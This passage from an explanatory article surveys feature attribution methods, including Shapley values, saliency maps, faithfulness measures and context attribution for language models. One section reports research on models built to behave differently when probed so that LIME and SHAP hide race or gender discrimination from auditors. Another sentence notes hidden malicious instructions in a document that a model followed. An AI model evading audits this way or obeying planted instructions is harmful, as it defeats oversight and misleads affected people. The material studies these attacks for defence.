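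The right group also depends on the person asking. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) describes someone who wants to be compared only with people of similar age and income. That choice effectively sets the attributions for age and income to zero. It is reasonable if the person already accepts those differences, but it would hide age discrimination from an auditor.

### Trying every combination

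When there is one baseline and only a few features differ, a user can list every combination, or hybrid, of the two cases. The table shows the four hybrids of applicants A and B, first for the original lender and then for an imaginary second lender whose score is the larger of the two numbers, capped at 1.

| Years in the job | Months of savings | Original lender's score | Second lender's score |
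|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from B) | 0 (from B) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (from A) | 0 (from B) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (from B) | 3 (from A) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (from A) | 3 (from A) | 1 | 1 |

For the original lender, adding A's year in the job first gains nothing, and then adding the savings gains 1. In the opposite order, the year gains 1. Each feature averages 0.5, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). For the second lender, whichever feature comes first gains 1 and the other gains nothing, so the Shapley values are the same. But B needs both changes to get a loan from the original lender and only one to get a loan from the second. B can't tell which situation applies from the Shapley values, or from the (1, 0) that Integrated Gradients gives.

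A Shapley value is an average, so the effect of changing one feature alone can't be recovered from it. Kumar and colleagues point out that this effect is only one of the contributions being averaged. They show that whenever a payoff is zero until every feature is present, all the features get equal shares.

Shapley values can still distinguish some of the roles that features play. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) considers a rule that returns yes if x1 is present along with either x2 or both x3 and x4. The comparison case lacks all four and also differs in a fifth feature that the rule ignores. The Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. They correctly rank x1 highest and give the fifth feature zero, whereas a plain list of differences would include it, but a reader couldn't recover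 the rule from the five numbers.

A table can also show that one change is enough. Applicant C, with two years in the job and no savings, scores 0. The hybrid with A's year in the job and C's savings is (1, 0), which also scores 0. The hybrid with C's two years and A's savings is (2, 3), which scores 2, so C needs only A's savings. With C as the baseline for A, the Shapley values are −0.5 and 1.5, the same as the Integrated Gradients attributions.

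The number of hybrids doubles with each feature that differs between the two cases. Ten differing columns give 1,024 hybrids, which are easy to compute but too many to read. Comparing two photographs would require dividing them into a few large patches first. The method is most practical for records that differ in only a few columns.

### Correlated features

Hybrids can be impossible when features are correlated. In a lender's data, large loans go with large repayments, so an application that combines one person's loan amount with another's monthly repayment may not make sense. There are two main ways to choose replacement values in such cases. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the remaining features. Conditional SHAP (also called observational) draws them only from cases consistent with the remaining features.

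Merrick and Taly show how much this matters with the example of a removals company whose model recommends hiring every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of the applicants in its data and all of the good lifters. A man who is a good lifter scores 1, 0.1 above the average. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole 0.1 to being male. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to being a good lifter, because knowing that an applicant lifts well implies that he is a man. The model never uses lifting ability, so the conditional explanation makes it look fairer than it is.

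In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, one by one. Predicted risk fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one, because the interventional ranking credits only features that the model uses, which they call being true to the model. They also simulated a drug response caused by 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out, which they call being true to the data.

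Kumar and colleagues consider neither interventional nor conditional SHAP a good solution. Interventional SHAP runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data, where the model's scores may mean little. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the features depend on one another. Adding an exact copy of an existing column can also change every attribution, even if the model's scores stay the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two methods as controversial.

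The interventional version is better suited to explaining why a lender treated two applicants differently, because that is a question about the model. If the two applicants are nearly identical, inputs that combine their features will also usually resemble real applications, so impossible inputs are less of a problem than with a baseline drawn from the whole population.

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published *Explainability in machine learning*, which simulates how correlation between features affects their rankings. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting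 model and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset. They repeated everything 500 times.

With independent features, the rankings almost matched the true order of the weights. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In many runs, one of the three most important features ranked outside the top ten. The researchers suggest grouping related features, or testing how the output changes under structured "what if" variations, which a table of hybrids does on a small scale.

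The simulation may exaggerate how badly the methods describe the models, because it compares each ranking with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. When two features are correlated, a model can rely on the wrong one and still predict well. An explanation that correctly reported this would get a lower score. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, make the same objection to scoring against fixed correct answers in general, since it rewards identical explanations for models that work differently. The simulation is better evidence that these tools can mislead people about what drives outcomes in the world.

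### Models built to mislead explainers

A dishonest developer can exploit these methods' dependence on altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial, so the explanations from LIME and SHAP mostly reflected the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues used data on reoffending, local crime rates and German credit. The underlying models decided purely by race or, for credit, by gender. When the disguise used one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first in every test case for the first two datasets and in 91% of the credit cases. The disguise moved SHAP's top ranking away from race or gender in 84% of the reoffending cases, 100% of the crime cases and 85% of the credit cases. With two decoys, it worked less often against SHAP, in 67% of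 the reoffending cases and 71% of the crime cases. The models built to fool SHAP also reproduced the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases.

The trick works only if the model can distinguish altered inputs from real ones. A comparison of two real, near-identical cases is therefore harder to manipulate. If two applicants differ only in race and get different decisions, the model has no artificial input to detect. An auditor would have to find such a pair, though, or invent a convincing match for a real applicant.

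Researchers have proposed several defences. *SHLIME* (2025) reports that combining LIME and SHAP can substantially improve bias detection. Rawal and colleagues' AXE test checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's outputs for similar real cases. It detected all the disguised explanations. *Rule of Thumb* avoids altered inputs. It fits a single additive model to recorded inputs and outputs while hiding features at random, and measures how much each value helps to predict the output. Like conditional SHAP, it can credit a feature that the model never uses. It also can't show what would have happened to B with A's savings, because it never runs the model on a changed application.

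These explanations do not prove that a model is fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 attack that exploits LIME's definition of closeness to show auditors different neighbouring cases from those shown to the people affected. It also cites a 2022 proof that such deception remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

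## Whether attribution scores reflect what the model does

Attributions can add up correctly and still mislead readers. People tend to assume that raising a feature with a large positive attribution would raise the score, and that changing a feature with zero attribution would make no difference. Neither assumption is reliable for the most widely used methods.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

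*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the score responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ and the others stay the same. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls", and has to choose between them from the attributions alone. Let p be the probability of choosing correctly when the score rises and q the probability when it falls, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Someone who flips a coin has p = q = 0.5, and someone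 who always answers "rises" has p = 1 and q = 0. In both cases, p + q = 1. The theorem states that no way of reading the attributions does better:

p + q ≤ 1

There are two main assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about, as is usually true of a black image or an all-zero application. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition at moderate sizes because they compute piecewise linear functions.

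The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For such a model, linearity and completeness together force the feature's attribution to equal the input's score minus the baseline's score. The attribution therefore depends only on those two scores, not on whether the score is rising or falling at the input. Suppose a lender's score depends only on months of savings, the applicant has one month, and the baseline is zero. In one model, the score equals the months of savings. In another, it rises from 0 to 1.5 over the first half-month and then falls by 1 for each further month. Both models score 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method gives savings an attribution of +1. Yet slightly more savings would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any two behaviours the user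 might want to tell apart.

Attributions could still be reliable for most models even if a theorem shows that they fail in the worst case. One test of this used curves too simple for the theorem to cover, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in more than 25% but fewer than 50% of the models.

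### What the theorem leaves standing

For a linear model, attributions give the right answer because the slope is the same everywhere. The plain gradient is also right for infinitesimal changes, since that is what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be wrong even for such changes, because they depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

Users can also run the model on changed inputs and compare the scores. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the model's score never changes by more than the input does. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the score by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but two nearly identical applications may differ in only two or three columns. A table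 of hybrids, as in the previous section, then shows directly how those columns affect the score.

The first assumption also fails when the baseline is the other case in an O-contrast and both cases lie within the range the user is asking about. If two applicants differ only in years in the job, at 0.51 and 0.49, the attribution from one to the other is the difference between their scores, so it can't have the wrong sign. It doesn't show how the model would score an applicant at 0.6, though, and the theorem would apply again to a question about that.

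Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attribution methods whose scores vary smoothly with the input can give wrong advice on what to change when a case is close to the boundary between two model outputs. Nearly identical cases with different outputs often lie near this boundary.

The theorem would matter little if ordinary training produced only well-behaved networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded the networks' outputs. From these they determined whether raising a feature raises the output on average and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature.

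SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, which users rarely ask about. SHAP's poor results on tabular data matter more, since people use it to decide which field of an application to change.

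### Ranking correlated features

Rankings that must hold for more than one trained model face a separate limit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the order of the attributions in each model, a stable one is the same for every model, and a complete one orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

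The proof assumes only that, for a pair of correlated features, there are two models that rank them in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. This step is simple, and the more substantial argument is that the assumption usually holds. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that predicts equally well, with the two attributions swapped.

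Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, and SHAP ranks income first in about half the versions and debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. They propose averaging the importance scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a refused applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision. A ranking from that model can be faithful to it even if retraining would change the order.

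Explanations also vary between different types of model that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared such models 93,510 times across 20 datasets. The models' top three features, as ranked by SHAP, differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons and had no overlap in 8.0%. This doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP is wrong, because models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But an explanation of one model isn't a reliable guide to how another reached the same prediction.

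### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and drawing a new map after each replacement.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map, with signs included, fell to zero almost at once.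 Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. Software that displays absolute values hides the changes in sign.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, although the network had learned nothing about what digits look like. The maps that changed least also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a network. When two photographs get different labels, the differences between two such maps may therefore come only from the photographs.

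Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map should highlight it, but a random network may respond to it too. Similar maps from the trained and random networks could then both be reasonable. They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

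Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed visibly from those of random networks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients, and that it may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones. They tested only these two methods and judged the maps by looking at examples. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. On an ordinary photograph of one centred object, though, the method may give the same map whether or not the network has learned anything.

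### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Deletion tests check whether the features that a method ranks highest affect the model's score. The tester replaces features with a baseline value, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. Insertion tests start from the baseline and add features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Testers plot the scores from each test as a curve and summarise it by the area under it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher results are better.

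Deletion and insertion tests can't always distinguish one attribution from another. For applicant A in the loan network, deleting either feature first reduces the score from 1 to 0, and inserting either first leaves it at 0. The results are therefore the same whether years in the job or savings is ranked first. The tests can't show whether the (1, 0) from Integrated Gradients or the (0.5, 0.5) from Shapley values is a better description.

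Deletion also creates unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with hundreds of greyed-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output score may fall because the image is strange rather than because those pixels mattered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites several studies of how this affects test results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted pixels. A developer could therefore choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

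A 2019 procedure called ROAR removes the highest-ranked features from the images and trains a new network on what remains, so that the network is used to the gaps. A large drop in accuracy then suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information. But the procedure tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognised cats by the left ear, and a saliency map correctly highlighted it. With the left ear removed from every image, the new network could learn to use the right ear and be just as accurate, so the correct map would score poorly.

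When the question is about two similar cases, replacing the values removed from one with those from the other avoids much of this difficulty without retraining.

### Bright and prominent features

In 2019, researchers using layer-wise relevance propagation found that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. The case became a leading example of what attribution can reveal. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a watermark receives attribution because the network relies on it or because it stands out.

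One experiment used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict which animal was shown. In the second, it appeared on half of each and had no predictive value. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

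The first group of networks did use the watermark as a clue. On test images with the same 80–20 pattern, a randomly chosen dog had a 92% chance of scoring higher for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat. When the watermark was equally common on both animals, the chance fell to 79%.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was usually about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever version the network had trained on. For the networks that had seen watermarks in training, the table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The last two rows are comparisons that use no network.

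| Method | Whether the test image has a watermark | Whether the watermark was a clue in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule | 70% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | none |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | none |

To separate the effect of brightness from that of sharp edges, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. With Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, however, the watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still highlighted the watermark, which suggests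 that they respond more to edges.

A second study used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, some lightened or darkened. All methods except deconvolution gave more attribution to lightness in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

The study is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove the network learned to use it as a clue, but weaker evidence that attributions are unrelated to the network. The researchers took absolute values, which discards the signs that Adebayo and colleagues found most sensitive to the network's constants. A watermark can also affect a score without being a clue. When half of each class had a watermark, the accuracy of networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 87% on the same measure, so some attribution to the watermark may have been correct. Clark and colleagues point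 out that a network may also use an uninformative watermark to work out what lies underneath it. They used one type of network and the methods' default settings.

If two photographs differ only by a watermark, Integrated Gradients with the unmarked photograph as the baseline shows the watermark's effect more clearly than two separate heat maps. The attributions add up to the change in score that the watermark causes, however bright the watermark is.

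### Small changes that alter the explanation

Some tiny changes to an image greatly alter its saliency map without changing the predicted class. Researchers have built attacks that search for such changes, and many judge an attribution method partly by how well it resists them. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that this can penalise the explanation for a weakness in the network, which may treat two images very differently even when they look the same to a person. For one photograph, random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the predicted class in about half of the noisy copies, and noise up to 0.06 did so in 85%. Even when the class stays the same, the network's score for it may change a lot, and a good explanation should then change too.

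Their alternative compares explanations only for inputs that the network scores similarly. The measure is the average distance between g(x), the attribution for input x, and g(x̃), over inputs x̃ that are close to x and whose score for the predicted class is within δ of x's. Lower values mean a more robust method. They trained a separate generator for each image to produce these neighbours.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, using one accurate and one poorly trained network for each. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, whereas older measures often did not. On the small photographs, for example, one older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poorly trained one. The researchers wanted a consistent order, but consistency doesn't prove that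 the order is right.

Inputs with the same score can need different explanations. In the loan network, an applicant at (1, 1.01) and another at (1.01, 1) both score 1. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Both gradients are correct, because the first applicant is held back by time in the job and the second by savings. SmoothGrad with much wider noise than 0.01 would give both about (0.5, 0.5), which is more robust than the gradient but less accurate. Kiourti and colleagues similarly found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method in their experiments but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well attributions predict the effect of removing features.

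Robustness is a poor guide to which method best explains an O-contrast. Robustness measures give high scores to explanations that stay the same when the output does, so a blank map would score perfectly. To explain why two nearly identical inputs got different outputs, an attribution has to show which small difference mattered.

### Disagreement among methods

Different attribution methods often give different answers for the same input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) compared the regions that several methods highlighted in thousands of photographs. On one standard collection, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, where 1 means identical regions. If two regions are the same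 size, an overlap of 0.4 means they share about 57% of each region's area.

Disagreement between methods is not always a sign of error. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only when the methods explain the same score, use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way. A gradient describes a very small change and a SHAP value describes the replacement of a feature, so there is little reason to expect them to match. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they treat effects that depend on several features together. When features are correlated, differences in how methods fill in missing ones are enough to cause disagreement, even if the model only adds up the features' separate effects.

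The loan network is an example of the second cause. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the joint effect of applicant A's two features differently, even with the same score and baseline, and more computation won't remove the difference.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Somani and Prasad suggest that a region is probably meaningful if several different methods highlight it, but in the watermark study, five methods highlighted the watermark and so did an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

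### Disagreement among measures of faithfulness

Measuring which method is most faithful doesn't settle the matter, because the measures disagree as well. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and do not compare saliency maps fairly. Shanklin and colleagues give a small example in which three common measures contradict one another:

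- **Infidelity** uses the attributions to predict how the score will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the score when only the highest-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the score when the highest-ranked features are removed. Higher is better.

Their example has four features that are either on or off. With all four on, the model's score is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions for this input. Infidelity is calculated by changing one feature at a time, and the other two measures use the two highest-ranked features.

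| Attribution | Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is best on one measure (in bold), and any two measures rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution predicts every single-feature change perfectly. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Features 3 and 4 seem unimportant one at a time because each can largely replace the other, but removing both lowers the score by 19.

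Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to represent the model accurately is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to mean, so they don't treat any of the three measures as the single correct one. Naming two features could mean that the output depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. An evaluator also has to decide which altered inputs to use and how to combine the results. The analysis covers only measures based on a model's scores, so testing whether an explanation matches the network's internal steps would require a different kind of evidence.

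Shanklin and colleagues consider three grounds for a choice: what the explanation is meant to explain, what rules govern it, and what purpose it serves. For a letter telling someone why a lender refused them, all three favour comparison with an applicant who was only just approved. The question is why the lender refused rather than approved. Official US guidance gives comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an example. The letter should also help people see where they fell short. For features that act together, the three grounds favour different choices, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

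The difference between sufficiency and comprehensiveness matters to applicant B, who has neither time in the job nor savings. Suppose an explanation of A's approval names only years in the job, and the evaluator replaces removed features with B's values. With the original lender, removing A's year lowers the score from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is as good as it can be. Keeping only the year also gives a score of 0, so sufficiency is as bad as it can be. Both results reverse with the second lender, whose score is the larger of the two numbers, capped at 1, because removing the year changes nothing and the year alone is enough for approval. The Shapley values were identical for the two lenders, but B can learn from these two measures together whether a year in the job would have been enough.

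## Attribution for language models

The methods described so far explain one score for one input. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-token answer therefore comes from 300 choices, each with its own attribution and an input that includes everything written so far.

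The features are usually the tokens of the prompt. The network represents each token as an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a gradient method must combine that many derivatives into one score per token. It can add up their absolute values, or multiply each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. When the prompt contains long documents, scores for whole sentences or passages are easier to read than scores for tokens.

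A long answer has no obvious single score to explain. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but it depends on choices of wording as well as choices of fact. Users can instead explain the probability of one statement, given the prompt and the answer up to that point, but this can hide an earlier, decisive step. If an answer begins with "No", the next sentence may depend mostly on that word, and the sentence's attribution won't show what in the prompt led to the "No".

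### Why one word rather than another

Predicting even a single token involves several factors, such as grammar and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Plain attribution usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also fit, so "from" alone doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

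Contrastive attribution explains a margin instead, the score for the token produced minus the score for a chosen alternative:

m(x) = q(y | x) − q(y′ | x)

Here q(y | x) is the score of token y after prompt x, y is the token produced and y′ is the foil. Token i's attribution is the fall in the margin when that token is removed, m(x) − m(x without i). A faster version uses the gradient of the margin. The scores in this table are invented to show the difference:

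| Prompt | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you stop the dog from | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The same without "from" | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The same without "dog" | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Can you stop the baby from | 4 | 8 | −4 |

In an invented example, plain attribution for the output "barking" gives "from" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, while contrastive attribution, which explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than another word, gives them 0 and 4. In Yin and Neubig's real example, "dog" likewise contributed to predicting "barking" over "crying", and "stop" contributed to predicting "barking" over "walking".

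Attributing the margin m(x), the score of "barking" minus the score of "crying", answers a P-contrast, which asks why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying" after this prompt. An O-contrast asks why the prompt about a dog got "barking" while the one about a baby got "crying". Its answer has to explain the difference between the two prompts' margins, m(x) − m(x′), which is 3 − (−4) = 7. Only one word differs, so the swap accounts for all 7. Deleting "dog" accounts for only 4, because it compares the prompt with a broken sentence instead of the one about the baby. If the prompts differ in several places, the user has to divide the total among them, either by using the second prompt as the baseline or by making a table of hybrids of the two prompts.

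Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attribution on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the next word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending incorrectly in "herself". Contrastive attributions ranked the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers", higher than plain attributions did, and plain attributions didn't always beat random scores. Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 scored as more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with a plain gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one.

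In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) compute the margin's parts more directly. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, adds each layer's output to a running total, so the final score is a sum of contributions. Their method traces each contribution back to the prompt. If two inner representations add 10 and 4 to a score, and a word makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, the word is credited with 5 + 1 = 6. When GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have", this method picked out the subject, "report", while two gradient methods and word removal did not.

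These grammar tests check whether an attribution highlights the word that a person would expect. A model could choose the right verb based on other words, and a faithful attribution would then score badly.

### Which passage led to a statement

A person who gives a chatbot several documents may want to know which of them led to a particular claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates this with a method much like LIME. It divides the documents into sources, usually sentences, and makes copies of the prompt, each omitting about half of the sources at random. For each copy, it records the probability p that the model gives to the original statement and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear model that predicts this value from the sources present. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero, since only a few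 sources usually matter, and the remaining coefficients are the attributions. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

The sources that led to a statement don't necessarily support it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence, but a tool that looks for supporting evidence would find none. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

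Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They used two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, removing random groups of sources and comparing the actual effects with those the attributions predicted. ContextCite's rank correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates the removal of one source at a time, scored 0.75 to 0.94. TokenShapley, which relies on the model's inner representations, scored 0.11 to 0.56.

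Trinh and colleagues then trained each model further on some of the passages that they later supplied with cybersecurity questions. After this training, the methods ranked the passages quite differently, with an overlap of between 0.34 and 0.56 with the old rankings, where 1 means identical. Three of the four methods also gave lower scores overall. None was much better than chance at distinguishing new passages from those the model had already learned.

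A passage that supports the answer can get a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues therefore consider these attributions unfaithful, but if the model would give the same answer without the passage, the score correctly describes the effect of removing it. Similarly, if a network can recognise a cat from either ear, removing one ear doesn't change the output. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a passage is irrelevant, and the same document can get different scores from two versions of a model that give the same answer.

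### The cost of long prompts

Removing each source in turn takes one model run per source, which is slow for a prompt of thousands of tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights to attribute answers faster. A transformer computes these weights to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Many units called heads each produce their own set of weights, and simply averaging them gives poor attributions for some models. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by comparing its weights with the effects of removing tokens. Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are about as accurate as those from fitting a new linear model to many removals. AT2 can also attribute a reasoning model's final answer to the reasoning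 it wrote beforehand.

Other methods trade accuracy for speed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives, took 1,230 seconds to explain 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds but lowered its score on a faithfulness test from 0.58 to 0.54.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) proved that the number of model runs needed to estimate the effect of removing each token need not grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, the algorithm needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee depends on a stability condition, which requires the joint effects of many tokens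 to shrink quickly as more tokens are involved. Liaw and colleagues found patterns consistent with this condition in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but a prompt in which many details matter only in combination could violate it.

Relevance propagation takes even less compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version for transformers that needs only one backward pass. The original rules were designed for weighted sums, but transformers also multiply computed quantities together and rescale them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that both operations need new rules.

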